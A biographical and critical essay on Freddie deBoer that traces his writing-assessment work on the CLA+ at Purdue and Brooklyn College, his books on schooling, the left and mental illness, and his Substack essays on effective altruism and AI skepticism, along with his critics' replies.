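# Freddie deBoer: from writing assessment at Purdue to essays on Substack

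## Graduate study and assessment work, to 2020

Fredrik "Freddie" deBoer (born 1981) is an American essayist and self-described Marxist who writes about education, mental illness and the politics of the left. People who follow artificial intelligence mostly know him as a skeptic. Since 2023 he has argued that its promoters oversell it, and in February 2026 he publicly offered a bet on its economic effects. Before that, he spent roughly a decade studying how to measure student learning and then working in the field.

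DeBoer grew up in Middletown, Connecticut, the son of a professor and a nurse. He earned a BA in English from Central Connecticut State University in 2004 and began blogging in 2008. On the *Academics* page of his website, he also lists 18 months in a public school district, mostly as an aide in a program for students with severe emotional disturbance, and four years of test-preparation work. He earned an MA in writing and rhetoric from the University of Rhode Island in 2011 and a PhD from Purdue University, in Indiana, in 2015.

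His doctorate is formally in English, but his field was rhetoric and composition, the study of writing and how to teach it, which American universities usually house in their English departments. He specialized in assessment, which measures what students as a group have learned, rather than how one student did in one course, so that a college can judge its own teaching. At Purdue he took courses in statistics and experimental design, and from 2013 to 2015 he helped develop the university's test of spoken English and rated speech samples for it.

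### The CLA+ at Purdue

DeBoer's dissertation, *The CLA+ and the Two Cultures* (2015), examined the Collegiate Learning Assessment Plus, a standardized test that the Council for Aid to Education, a New York nonprofit, sells to colleges. The test's first version, the CLA, became famous in 2011, when Richard Arum and Josipa Roksa used it in their book *Academically Adrift* to argue that American students learn little at college. A later study by the Council, with a much larger sample, found considerably more improvement, but people remembered the book's bleaker message.

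The main part of the CLA+ is a 60-minute essay. The student takes the role of someone who has to make a decision and receives a file of tables, charts and conflicting opinions, only some of it reliable and relevant. She must choose a course of action and defend it using evidence from the file. Trained human raters score the essay on analysis and problem solving, writing effectiveness, and writing mechanics (grammar, spelling, sentence structure). The student then has 30 minutes to answer 25 multiple-choice questions on scientific and quantitative reasoning, critical reading, and finding the faults in an argument.

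The multiple-choice section was new in 2013, which interested deBoer because Richard Shavelson, one of the test's designers, had earlier boasted that the CLA had no such items. The Council also stopped testing only a sample of students on some of the tasks and began selling a version in which every test-taker completes the whole test. DeBoer preferred the older practice because a college can learn what it needs to know from a decent sample without testing everyone else. He suspected that the Council made the change because its customers wanted more scores, but he said this was a guess.

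Purdue took up the test because its president, Mitch Daniels, wanted evidence that a Purdue degree was worth its price, in a form that could be compared with other universities' results. Daniels, a former Republican governor of Indiana, called *Academically Adrift* his "bible". In spring 2013 he appointed a task force, which recommended the CLA+. The faculty senate objected that curriculum and assessment belonged to the faculty, and doubted that the test was valid. The task force then proposed a trial.

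The trial recruited far fewer students than planned. Purdue had wanted to test a tenth of each college's undergraduates, 2,922 students in all. During orientation week in August 2014, it offered new students a $5 Starbucks card and got 289, split among the CLA+ and two rival tests. The 128 who took the CLA+ averaged 1157, against a national average of 1039, but the comparison is of little use because Purdue selects its students and these had not yet attended a class. The trustees still asked the faculty to pick a test for use from fall 2015. A faculty committee refused, calling the evidence "thin", and in April 2015, as deBoer was finishing at Purdue, the two sides agreed to wait a year and run another, larger trial.

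### What a gain score can show

Colleges differ enormously in whom they admit, so a raw average mostly reflects admissions. The Council therefore reports a gain, or "value added". It uses the SAT scores that students earned in high school to predict a college's average on the CLA+, separately for freshmen and seniors, and then computes

gain = (seniors' actual − seniors' predicted) − (freshmen's actual − freshmen's predicted).

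The CLA result is then compared with the usual figure at other colleges. DeBoer accepted that some correction of this kind is unavoidable, but he worried about how large it has to be, because SAT averages accounted for about three quarters of the variation in CLA averages across colleges. The Council replied that two tests can correlate strongly and still measure different abilities. DeBoer called this "reasonably sound thinking, but not quite persuasive". A test whose results are largely predictable from high school scores may be unable to distinguish good teaching from selective admissions.

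But he returned most often to the problem of effort. A good SAT score helps a teenager get into college, while a good CLA+ score does almost nothing for a senior. Suppose a college's freshmen score exactly as predicted, and its seniors would score 60 points above prediction if they tried. The true gain is 60 points. If the seniors don't try and score 50 points lower, the reported gain is only 10, although they know just as much. If seniors everywhere were equally unmotivated, colleges could still be compared, because the prediction for one college's seniors is based on the scores of seniors at other colleges, which would also fall. But motivation varies with which students take the test and what the college pays them, and the formula doesn't adjust for it. Even equally low effort everywhere would distort a claim about how much students learn in absolute terms, like the one in *Academically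 Adrift*.

The effect can be large. DeBoer cites a 2012 experiment by Ou Lydia Liu, Brent Bridgeman and Rachel Adler of the Educational Testing Service, which makes a competing test. They told some students, but not others, that their scores would go into a permanent file for faculty and administrators to see. The students who were told this scored higher at all three institutions, by as much as 0.68 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread).

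It is much less clear which way this biases a gain score. At Central Connecticut State, deBoer's old college, 70 percent of seniors but 34 percent of freshmen said they were highly motivated on the CLA, which would exaggerate learning. Diane Beaudoin, Purdue's director of assessment, told him she had seen the reverse on another test, with freshmen working for most of the hour and seniors clicking through in 15 minutes and asking for their $5. In the Purdue trial, 24 percent of freshmen said they gave their best effort on the essay and 13 percent on the multiple-choice questions, but nobody could know how hard the same students would try three and a half years later.

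DeBoer also reported that when students took the original CLA twice, their two scores correlated at only about 0.45, while the correlation for the averages of whole institutions was 0.80. The older test was therefore a much less reliable measure of individual students than of colleges, which raises doubts about the Council's plan to have graduates show their CLA+ scores to employers.

Still, he did not reject the test. He would have preferred that no one use it for high-stakes decisions, but if a president or a legislature insisted, he would take the CLA+ over many alternatives. It at least requires students to write. Its designers were career academics, and their theory that the abilities it tests cannot be separated gave faculty an argument against using it to rank departments, though he noticed that the scoring guide separates them anyway. He wanted faculties to build tests of their own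 disciplines alongside it, because a test of general reasoning does not measure how much history a history student has learned.

He also wanted the Council to be more open. He had originally planned to compare students' essays with their scores, but had to drop the plan because the Council does not release the essays to anyone, including the colleges that pay $35 a student.

Much of deBoer's argument assumes that testing was coming whatever professors thought. He had reasons to think so, since the Bush and Obama administrations had both pushed for measures of college learning and Daniels plainly would not drop the matter. But the Purdue faculty had just won a delay by arguing about research design, so professors had at least some room to negotiate.

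### The two cultures

The "two cultures" of the title are writing teachers and test developers, who disagree about what makes a test good. Test developers insist on reliability, meaning that the same work should get the same score no matter who marks it or when. Writing teachers care more about validity, meaning whether the test measures what it claims to measure. Since the mid-1980s they have preferred the portfolio, a collection of a student's revised work in several genres. A portfolio is much more like real writing than a timed essay is, but raters agree less on how to score it.

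DeBoer blamed the estrangement mostly on his own side. Writing research had once included plenty of experiments and counting. He argued that from around 1990, scholars who saw the classroom as a place to resist power came to treat numbers as the tool of the powerful, and graduate students stopped learning to use them. In September 2012 the field's leading journal, *College Composition and Communication*, devoted a special issue to broadening its methods, but he found no quantitative studies in the next ten issues. No writing scholars sat on the commissions that set national policy on colleges, and he admitted he could not tell whether this was a cause or a result of the estrangement. As a tactic, he advised that a few people in each generation learn statistics well enough to defend the rest, because administrators who want numbers will otherwise buy them from somebody else.

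DeBoer had a chance to try this at Purdue, where he coordinated an assessment of the first-year writing course in his last year. *Introductory Composition at Purdue 2014-2015 Assessment Report* (Bay, deBoer and colleagues, 2015) describes the assessment, which was meant to find out how the course was doing, not to judge any student or teacher. Instructors volunteered their students' papers, a colleague removed the names, and seven trained graduate students scored 209 timed essays and 57 research papers from 1 to 6. If two raters differed by more than a point, a third settled the score. The timed essays averaged 3.46 and the research papers 3.79, and raters came within a point of each other 84 and 86 percent of the time, respectively. That agreement is respectable, but two people choosing scores at random would come within a point 44 percent of the time. Bay, deBoer and colleagues also acknowledge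 that the sample was made up of volunteers.

As part of the same effort, deBoer published his one article in a language-research journal, "Evaluating the Comparability of Two Measures of Lexical Diversity", in *System* in 2014. It concerns the variety of vocabulary in a text, which researchers often use to judge learners' writing. The obvious measure is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It is well known that this ratio falls as a text gets longer, because writers repeat themselves, so a long essay seems to have a less varied vocabulary than a short one by the same person. Researchers have invented many indices to correct for this. They are worth comparing because, if two of them disagree about the same texts, a finding about learners' vocabulary may depend on which one the researcher chose.

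### New America and Brooklyn College

After finishing his degree, he stayed at Purdue as a lecturer on a limited contract. In March 2016 he continued the argument in *Standardized Assessments of College Learning* (deBoer, 2016), a paper written for New America, a Washington think tank, with money from the Lumina Foundation. NCTE, the national association of English teachers, noted in its *Report on Standardized Assessments of College Learning* that the paper accepts the usual complaints that such tests are reductive and ignore the disciplines, but does not dismiss the tests as invalid.

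Its recommendations follow closely from what he had seen at Purdue. As Higher Ed Dive summarized them, outsiders should check the tests, colleges should test samples of students, faculty and administrators should take part, and other evidence should accompany the scores. He also wanted to limit the stakes, though he conceded that they could not be zero. He was right to concede this, because students do not try when nothing is at stake. The point is awkward because high stakes for a college give it every reason to improve test-taking without improving teaching.

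DeBoer defended testing on left-wing grounds. He told eCampus News (2016) that rankings reward colleges for the students they admit, which he compared to "picking all the tall kids for your team" and then boasting of the team's height. Harvard, he said, could collect the best high school students in the country and never show that it had taught them anything. He argued that good assessment would let a college with ordinary students prove its worth, which he called a matter of social justice. His first book, *The Cult of Smart* (2020), makes a much stronger version of the argument that schools take credit for differences their students brought with them.

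Later in 2016 he went to work on the problem full time as Academic Assessment Manager at Brooklyn College, part of the City University of New York (CUNY), where he stayed until 2020. An office like this one helps professors find out whether their students are learning what the department says it teaches. The department sets the goals, and the office helps design a way to check whether students meet them, then gathers and analyzes the results. The office also reports to CUNY and state administrators and to accreditors, the private associations that periodically review American colleges and certify that they meet a standard.

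DeBoer says he built dozens of these systems. He also evaluated half a dozen commercial software packages for the purpose, and he advises other colleges not to buy one. He ran faculty workshops on teaching writing.

The job involved assessment closer to the homemade kind he had recommended than to the CLA+, and it had the weakness Daniels had pointed out to him in an email during the Purdue dispute. A measure that a college designs for itself may suit its courses very well, but it can't be used to compare that college with others.

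### Magazine writing

DeBoer also wrote for a general audience throughout these years. He lists pieces in *Harper's* and *Foreign Policy* in 2016, and in the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Washington Post* in 2017, on subjects that include suicide, Republican distrust of universities, and corporations' restrictions on speech. "Why We Should Fear University, Inc.", which *The New York Times Magazine* published in 2015, the year of his doctorate, is the best example of how the two careers influenced each other.

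In the first pages of his dissertation, deBoer described colleges adopting the vocabulary of big business, such as "disruption", "synergy" and "value-added", and administrators feeling pressure to pursue the goals that went with it. He had watched Mitch Daniels, a politician who became Purdue's president, run the university partly on those terms. He had also seen Daniels freeze tuition while student debt was climbing, and he credited him with going after administrative costs. In 2016, the year he joined a college administration, deBoer gave an invited talk on the same theme, "Corporatism and the Future of the American University", at the annual meeting of the colleges' national association.

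## Books and the move to Substack, 2020 to 2026

DeBoer published *The Cult of Smart* in 2020, his last year at Brooklyn College. He had long complained that colleges claim credit for the students they select, and in the book he applies that complaint to American schooling as a whole. He then goes further and argues that academic talent is mostly unearned, so nobody's living should depend on having it.

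### The argument of *The Cult of Smart*

Nathan J. Robinson, who edits the left-wing magazine *Current Affairs*, reprinted deBoer's summary of the argument in a hostile review, *We Don't Know Our Potential* (2020). DeBoer argues that work for people without much education became scarce in the late 20th century, and college became the only dependable route to a secure living. Yet only a third of American adults hold a bachelor's degree. Politicians blamed teachers and their unions, and put their faith in vouchers and publicly funded but privately run charter schools.

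DeBoer thinks education reformers misread the problem. Students differ in academic ability, and he says hundreds of studies find that genes can explain between 50 and 80 percent of the variation in educational results. Schools can teach most children a good deal, but they do little to change how students rank against one another. When reformers report dramatic gains, he suspects that they have lowered the standard for graduation or kept the weakest students from taking the test.

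DeBoer's moral argument is that nobody chooses her genes or parents, so a student no more earns a gift for algebra than an heir earns a fortune. He therefore thinks equality of opportunity is the wrong aim for the left, because even without racism and poverty, people would still rise and fall by talent, which is just as much a matter of luck. He also objects to social mobility as a goal, since one person's climb up the ranking is another's fall, and would rather raise the minimum standard of living.

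The "cult" of the title is the belief that intelligence determines what a person is worth. DeBoer recalls an immigrant mother who praised her older son's mathematics but said the younger one was "maybe not so smart". He was shocked, then realized he would have thought nothing of it if she had called the boy unathletic. As the philosopher Agnes Callard (2020) explains in *A More Perfect Meritocracy*, deBoer also finds it inconsistent that progressives who would never blame someone for depression or a drinking problem treat school grades as a matter of hard work.

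His proposals for the near term are a mixture:

- free childcare and preschool for everyone, which he admits won't raise academic ability but which would help struggling families
- a legal dropout age of 12
- looser graduation requirements, so that algebra does not keep anyone from a diploma
- an end to charter schools
- an economy in which people can do well without a degree

The last of these is more a hope than a policy. He also argues for Medicare for All, a universal basic income, a federal jobs guarantee and, as the Washington Examiner's reviewer noted in *A prayer for the untalented*, communism. In a closing chapter he imagines life under socialism, where applying to college is like applying for a library card and nobody takes the SAT. In his dissertation, by contrast, he had looked for a standardized test that colleges would find acceptable.

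### What kind of Marxist

DeBoer calls himself a Marxist "of an old-school variety", and Reason's *Freddie deBoer* introduces him as a third-generation Marxist. His belief in unequal talent is compatible with that tradition, since Marx's slogan "from each according to his ability, to each according to his needs" presupposes that abilities differ.

He is less clear about what he wants to equalize. His summary of the book calls for "equality of outcomes" through cash transfers and a redistribution of power. But in the book he says the left has obsessed over equality and should pursue whatever meets people's needs and lets them flourish. These positions are compatible if he means equal comfort for people of unequal talent, but a high minimum standard of living would meet people's needs and let them flourish without making outcomes equal.

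DeBoer is a Marxist, but on his newsletter's introductory page, *Where am I? How did I get here?*, he writes that it makes little sense to apply Marxism to present conditions, given "the philosophy's current irrelevance".

### Heritability and race

The genetic part of the argument depends on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic variation. In the simplest model,

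heritability = genetic variance ÷ (genetic variance + environmental variance).

Researchers often estimate heritability from twins. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If the scores of identical twins correlate at 0.8 and those of fraternal twins at 0.5, a rough estimate of heritability is twice the difference, or 0.6. This method assumes that both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments.

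A trait can be highly heritable and still change. IQ scores have a variance of 225, so with a heritability of 0.6, genetic differences account for 135 of that and environmental differences for 90. If better schooling raised every child's score by 14 points, the variance and the heritability would stay the same. British children's average scores did rise by 14 points over about 70 years, much too fast for genetic change to be the reason. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect.

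If a government halved the environmental variance to 45 by making homes and schools more alike, heritability would rise to 135 ÷ 180, or 0.75. DeBoer himself points out that as environments become more equal, a larger share of the remaining difference is genetic.

Heritability within a group also can't explain a gap between groups. DeBoer strongly rejects genetic explanations of the gap in test scores between Black and white Americans, and in a blog post, *Addressing some complaints*, he explains why this is consistent with the rest of his view. He imagines a society that straps heavy weight belts onto Black and Hispanic people at birth and then measures how high everyone can jump. Genes would still affect who jumps higher within each group, but the belts would cause the difference between the groups. The belts represent white supremacy, and deBoer expects the test score gap to disappear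 when white supremacy does.

The analogy shows that the two beliefs are compatible, but not that the whole gap is environmental. To support that claim, Robinson notes that Black Americans gained five or six IQ points on white Americans between 1972 and 2002, again too fast for a genetic explanation.

### The critics

Although deBoer had written for Robinson's magazine and Robinson credits him with inspiring him to take up political writing, Robinson thought the book's central argument failed logically. He asks the reader to imagine someone growing cactuses and orchids indoors. However much the grower varies the water, plant food and sunlight, the cactuses reach one foot and the orchids two, so he concludes that cactuses are naturally shorter. Then he takes the plants outside, and the cactuses catch up. He had never tested the effect of the indoor environment they shared. In the same way,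 Robinson argues, a study of children in existing schools cannot show what they would do in a radically different one.

Robinson's logic is right, and it weakens any claim that genes set a ceiling. His plant example is less helpful as evidence about schools. The example works because moving the plants outdoors helps one kind more than the other, whereas a general rise in scores, like the Flynn effect, can leave everyone's rank unchanged. Robinson shows that some way of teaching might close the gap between the best and worst students, but he does not identify one that has.

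DeBoer had already answered his scientific critics in *If genes contribute nothing my conclusions are all the same*. He called himself a "(well read) total amateur" in genetics and said he could not settle the controversy and didn't need to. He argued that environmental influences can be as hard to undo as genetic ones. His difficult childhood, for example, shaped his personality, and he could think of no policy that would have prevented it. His moral argument requires only that students are unequal, for whatever reason, and that neither they nor their teachers control the result.

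This saves the moral argument, but without genes, deBoer's belief that schools can't make students equal rests on the failure of past attempts. Robinson replied that the United States has never really tried, because it has never given its weakest students the best teaching. In 2022 deBoer was still challenging people who deny the genetic case, as the biologist Jerry Coyne reported in the blog post *Freddie deBoer attacks blank slateism*.

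Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, examined the record of reform more closely in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. DeBoer quotes him in the introduction, and Alexander agrees that intelligence is mostly innate and has nothing to do with human worth. But he thinks deBoer sometimes says that schools can't be improved and sometimes only that they can't be improved without limit. DeBoer himself cites a study in which individual tutoring had an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 66th percentile. If every student had a tutor, their ranking might not change, but they would all know more, which seems a good enough reason to hire tutors.

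They also disagree about Success Academy, a chain of New York charter schools whose students are 94 percent minorities and whose math results rank in the top 1 percent of the state's schools. DeBoer thinks the chain sheds its weaker students and benefits from bright Ivy League graduates who teach for a year or two before moving on. Alexander points out that a randomized trial could separate the effect of good teaching from that of selection. The one he found was small and somewhat ambiguous, but he thought it showed a real effect. It is weak evidence for either celebrating the chain or closing it.

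Alexander's best objection concerns merit. A patient who needs a difficult operation will pay more for a surgeon who did well in medical school, whether or not the surgeon deserves her talent. DeBoer's attack on desert doesn't answer this objection. He concedes that even under socialism some people will be better at certain jobs, and that society will have to "carefully navigate" the matter. He could propose that the best surgeons operate for the same pay as everyone else, but then he would have to explain why enough people would go through the training.

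Callard accepts that genes matter but still wants to keep the idea of earned success. She thinks people should credit the successful for their achievements and blame failure on bad luck, as friends do when one wins a prize and another loses a job. Nobody thinks less of a champion runner for being born fast, or despises other people for being slow. She would guarantee everyone a decent life and reward achievement on top of it.

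In practice this is close to what deBoer wants for the people at the bottom, and it shows that unearned talent does not by itself rule out unequal rewards. It works less well when rewards are scarce, because if a college has one place left, the applicant who doesn't get it loses something real even if everyone treats her kindly.

Reviewers further to the right doubted that the cult exists. Michael Petrilli, an education reformer, called deBoer's picture of American meritocracy a caricature in Education Next's *A Utopian Gets Real About the Limits of Schooling*. DeBoer had spent his life in college towns, and Petrilli suggested that he visit a typical high school to see whether the popular kids were the honors students or the athletes. Petrilli's point about teenagers is fair, but employers don't hire on popularity, and deBoer's complaint is mostly about who gets a good job.

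In 2021 Gideon Lewis-Kraus of *The New Yorker* placed deBoer on a "hereditarian left" with the psychologists Kathryn Paige Harden and Eric Turkheimer, who also think that social policymakers should take genetic differences into account. The label is useful, but the people it groups together disagree. DeBoer quotes Turkheimer's insistence that genetic influence is real, while Robinson quotes his statement that one can estimate heritability in "near-perfect ignorance" of how genes produce their effects.

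### The newsletter

When the book came out, deBoer was running short of work. He says that CUNY fired him, and that over the following year he applied for dozens of jobs and got one offer, at $15 an hour. Substack, a company that hosts paid email newsletters, then offered him a contract through its Substack Pro program, which he signed in early March 2021.

Substack normally keeps 10 percent of a newsletter's subscription revenue. Writers in its Pro program got a guaranteed sum for the first year, and in return the company kept 85 percent of that year's subscription revenue. In *Why we pay writers*, Substack says it designed the program to take on more of the risk, so that writers would be paid for a year's work even if nobody subscribed. DeBoer's advance was $135,000, in four installments.

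He published his accounts that December in *State of the Newsletter*, and expected revenue to reach about $200,000 by the end of the contract. If that is what subscribers paid over the year, he made $135,000 plus 15 percent of $200,000, or $165,000. The ordinary terms would have given him $180,000, before card fees. He knew that he had made less under the contract, but didn't regret it, given the state he had been in when he signed. By early 2022 the projection had risen to $210,000, according to The Fine Print's *What Is Substack For?*, and he decided to stay on the ordinary terms.

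The price was $5 a month or $50 a year, so $200,000 implies around 4,000 paying subscribers. The free audience was much larger. His main posts averaged about 40,000 views, and the biggest passed 160,000. These figures are five years old and come from the newsletter's first year.

DeBoer said he aimed to write as he had when he blogged for free, and to say what he thinks people in politics and the media are afraid to say. He criticizes progressives harshly but calls the "anti-woke" tendency "intellectually and politically bankrupt", and he estimated that only a fifth of his posts could be considered anti-woke. The rest cover books, films, education, mental illness and, increasingly since 2023, artificial intelligence. He admitted that money influences every writer, and said he would know it was time to quit if he ever wanted to write about Israel but held back because his posts on the subject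 lose him readers.

### *How Elites Ate the Social Justice Movement*

His second book, which Simon & Schuster published in 2023, grew out of the same quarrel with progressives. He had wanted to call it *No Justice, No Peace, No Progress*. In it, deBoer asks why the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020 achieved so little. Enormous crowds marched, and corporations and universities rushed to declare their support, but Congress then failed to pass a police reform bill.

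He blames a lack of concrete goals. A crowd that demands an end to racism gives a politician no specific measure to vote for, and the best-known specific demand, defunding the police, never had majority support. Without lasting local organizations, the protesters could not keep up the pressure once the marches ended.

Nonprofits and educated professionals filled the gap. Donors and foundations pay a nonprofit's staff, so the staff have to please people who are mostly comfortable with the existing order, and no membership can vote them out. College graduates, who do much of the organizing and most of the writing, bring the concerns of their own workplaces, such as correct language and diversity at the top. DeBoer doesn't think these concerns are worthless, but a company can satisfy them cheaply, and a poor Black family gets very little from them. He had made a related argument in an earlier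 essay, "The Iron Law of Institutions and the Left". The law holds that people care more about their standing within an institution than about its success.

His remedy is to organize around class. Black Americans are a minority and need allies to win elections, and he thinks people join a movement more reliably for higher wages or health care than out of guilt. Because Black Americans are poorer on average, programs for all poor people would help them disproportionately.

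This is a sensible account of coalition politics, but it explains the failure of 2020 too simply. Many states and cities did restrict chokeholds or change other police rules after the protests. The civil rights movement of the 1960s also relied on students, lawyers and foundation money, and it won major laws, so elite involvement can't be fatal in itself. Bernie Sanders ran for president twice on much the same program deBoer recommends and lost the Democratic nomination both times. Universal programs also do not directly address how the police treat people, which is what the crowds were protesting.

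Becca Rothfeld reviewed the book for *The Washington Post* under the headline "Should progressives want the support of the ruling classes?", and *The Wall Street Journal* titled its review "Left Against Itself".

### *The Mind Reels* and *All in Your Head*

DeBoer has often written about his bipolar disorder, and his two most recent books are about mental illness. Coffee House Press published *The Mind Reels*, his first novel to appear as a book, in 2025. He had already serialized another novel in his newsletter.

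Simon & Schuster published *All in Your Head* on October 27, 2026. *'I'm more woke than 90% of the population'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an interview published that day, traces the book to what deBoer calls "the gentrification of disability". By this he means that articulate people with milder conditions have taken over the public conversation and treat a diagnosis as an identity, while the severely ill are overlooked. DeBoer also attacks deinstitutionalization, the closing of the large state psychiatric hospitals from the 1950s onward, which he says left many of their would-be patients on the street or in jail. He wants to make it easier to commit people to treatment against their will.

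Early reviews have emphasized different halves of the book. Christianity Today's *How Mental Illness Became an Identity* (2026) presents it as a critique of an influencer-driven conversation that neglects the profoundly ill, while The Week's *Book reviews* (2026) describes deBoer airing his grievances with self-diagnosis. The connection between the halves is the hardest part to establish, because states emptied their hospitals decades before anyone announced a diagnosis on social media. Influencers can at most have made the damage harder to repair.

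## Essays on effective altruism and AI, 2023 to 2025

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Its best-known thinkers are the philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill. Committed members give a tenth of their income to groups like the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets in poor countries, where a donation does much more good than in rich ones. Many are also longtermists, who consider improving the far future a leading moral priority. Future people could vastly outnumber those alive today, so longtermists try to prevent human extinction, especially by artificial intelligence.

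DeBoer criticized effective altruism in 2022, and in late 2023 he rewrote his case from scratch in *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*. A jury had just convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and the movement's most famous donor, of fraud. DeBoer thought the scandal was revealing, but he said his objections didn't depend on it.

### The shell game

The Centre for Effective Altruism says it aims to identify the world's most pressing problems and the best solutions to them. DeBoer answers that everyone who sincerely gives to charity wants this, so it can't be a distinct philosophy. When he looks for something more specific, he finds debates about whether termites are sentient, a proposal to drive predators extinct to spare their prey, and a fixation on apocalyptic AI. If he objects to these, readers tell him to ignore the weirdos, and the conversation returns to the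 sensible aim of giving well. He calls this a shell game because he thinks the only good parts of effective altruism are the ones it shares with other charity. He would keep the bed net programs, encourage existing charities to use evidence, and drop the movement.

He also calls EA a Trojan horse for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall. He objects that a utilitarian would have to feed two starving strangers before his own starving child, or lie in court against an innocent man to stop a riot. He quotes the philosopher James Lenman, who argues that nobody can foresee an action's very long-term consequences, so a rule to maximize good gives no guidance.

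DeBoer also cites the blogger Sam Atis's argument that maximizing utility leads people to accept risks that eventually destroy everything. Suppose a bet has a 51 percent chance of doubling all the good in the world and a 49 percent chance of ending it. The expected result is 0.51 × 2, or 1.02 times the present amount, so a strict maximizer takes the bet every time. After ten rounds, the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840.

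Two bloggers published replies titled *Freddie deBoer Is Wrong About Effective Altruism*. American Dreaming's came first and answered two posts from 2022, while Omnizoid's answered the "Shell Game" essay.

American Dreaming and Omnizoid both reject the charge that effective altruism is banal. American Dreaming points out that it is not at all obvious to most people that a stranger 5,000 miles away could benefit more from their $50 than the local children's hospital. Omnizoid says that donors like the idea of effectiveness but almost never check for it, so money for animals goes mostly to pet shelters rather than to the billions of animals on factory farms.

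They are right, and deBoer's own essay supports their point. He says he will keep opposing the view that charitable money for the arts is misspent. EA asks donors to compare causes and not to fund a museum if the money would do more good elsewhere. DeBoer rejects that principle, so not everybody already accepts it.

DeBoer's charge that the movement is all weirdos is also too strong. By Omnizoid's figures, about half of EA funding goes to global health. Omnizoid also cites a list in which Scott Alexander, who had reviewed deBoer's *The Cult of Smart*, credits the movement with saving about 200,000 lives. But around a third of the funding goes to longtermist causes, which is too much to dismiss as a fringe.

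Omnizoid quotes Atis, too, this time in EA's defense. Atis thinks that anyone odd enough to give a kidney to a stranger will probably also take the suffering of wild animals seriously, so the movement can't have the good work without the strange ideas. This may explain how EA developed, but a donor today can buy bed nets without having a view on wild animals' suffering. Omnizoid accepts that there is nothing wrong with giving effectively without joining the movement, and deBoer recommends something close to that.

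DeBoer is more persuasive on what he calls the "denominator problem", which is that people can't agree on how to do the most good until they agree on what counts as good. Omnizoid replies that EA requires only the belief that helping others matters and that more help is better than less. That belief is enough to choose between two malaria charities, but not to weigh a child's life against better conditions for farmed shrimp, a cause Omnizoid supports. Evidence can show what a shrimp charity achieves, but ranking it against a charity that saves children depends on a contested value judgment.

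DeBoer's attack on utilitarianism is less successful. American Dreaming observes that every moral theory gives terrible answers in some extreme case, so a critic has to show that utilitarianism goes wrong more often than the alternatives, which he doesn't try to do. Lenman's argument is a bigger problem for longtermism than for bed nets, because researchers can count the deaths that nets prevent within a few years, while nobody can observe how today's work affects the year 3000.

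DeBoer offers little argument about longtermism itself and treats the danger from AI as a nerd's fantasy. Omnizoid replies that an AI catastrophe would also kill people alive now, so wanting to prevent one doesn't require caring about the far future. They therefore disagree partly about what AI is likely to become.

### Hubris and history

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. DeBoer soon argued that people were overstating its importance. *The Boston Globe* published his essay "The Hubris of AI Hype" in summer 2023, and in *Our Dystopian AI Future Isn't Skynet*, deBoer (2024) called it a good overview of his position.

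That same summer, in *The Eternal Recurrence of Human Hubris*, which Truthdig co-published with his newsletter, he argued from history that one should distrust anybody who claims to stand at its culmination. In 1899 the physicist Albert Michelson said that the most important laws of physics had all been discovered. Six years later Einstein published special relativity, which deBoer traced to a puzzle raised by Michelson's own experiment. He also cited the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organizers thought ten men could make a "significant advance" on language and abstract reasoning in two months.

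Dartmouth is a good warning about AI, but Michelson's story suits deBoer's purpose less well, because Michelson wrongly thought that no great change lay ahead. DeBoer says much the same about technology in *Where Are the AI Skepticism Stories?* (November 2023), where he describes the present as "the Big Normal", a long period of refinements after the real breakthroughs of about 1860 to 1960.

DeBoer also had technical doubts. He argued that a model's output must be derivative, "an average of averages", because it comes from more text or music than any person could absorb. Human minds need far less data. In the 1980s, deaf children in Nicaraguan schools invented a sign language with a full grammar despite very little exposure to language. This shows that people learn more efficiently than machines, but it doesn't show how capable machines can become with more data. DeBoer left that question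 open, though he suspected that progress might suddenly hit a limit.

DeBoer called the new AI tools "remarkable achievements" that might make many jobs obsolete. In 2024 he predicted that AI would gradually take over people's choices about what to watch and buy. He found this scarier than Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, because it seemed more plausible.

### The temporal Copernican principle

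In cosmology, the Copernican principle holds that humans do not observe the universe from a privileged position. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), deBoer applied the same rule to time, proposing that people should assume by default that they do not live in a particularly important period. He supposed that humanity would last 300,000 years and that a lucky person lives for 100. That lifetime, he wrote, is about 0.33 percent of the total, so it is unlikely to include the most important period. People are also likely to overrate their own era because consciousness puts each of them at the center of their own world.

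Alexander noted in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* in September 2024 that the figure is ten times too high. A century is 0.033 percent of 300,000 years, and a more typical life of 80 years is 0.027 percent. The error doesn't weaken deBoer's argument, since the correct number makes a special lifetime look even less likely. Alexander's main objection was that deBoer had counted the wrong thing.

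The share of years is the right starting estimate for an event that is equally likely in any year, such as an asteroid strike. But the greatest playwright in history is more likely to live when there are more people, and about 7 percent of everyone ever born is alive now. DeBoer mentions that figure but uses it only to show that people exaggerate how crowded the present is. Alexander argues that inventions depend more on the amount of technical and economic progress than on the number of years or people. The table gives Alexander's estimates of how much of that progress had occurred since deBoer was born, along with the shares of years and people.

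| What one counts | Share within one lifetime |
|---|---|
| Years of human existence | 0.03% |
| People ever born | 7% |
| Growth in world output, in dollars | 66% |
| Growth in world output, in proportional terms | 20% |
| Growth in productivity, in proportional terms | 15% |

World output tripled over deBoer's life, from about $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion, so two thirds of all the growth in dollars took place in that time. Alexander thinks proportional growth is a better measure, because raising a harvest from 10 bushels to 100 matters more than raising it from 10,000 to 10,100. By that measure the share is 20 percent, though it depends on the starting point. If one tripling is a fifth of all growth, the economy has tripled five times and is 243 times its original size. If the original size were a tenth as large, the share would fall to about 14 percent.

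Alexander estimates a 15 percent chance that the most exciting advance in history so far fell within deBoer's lifetime. He then uses the economist Robin Hanson's definition of a "singularity" as a change as large as the invention of farming or the Industrial Revolution. Because there have been two of these, he doubles the figure to roughly a 30 percent chance of another in a given lifetime.

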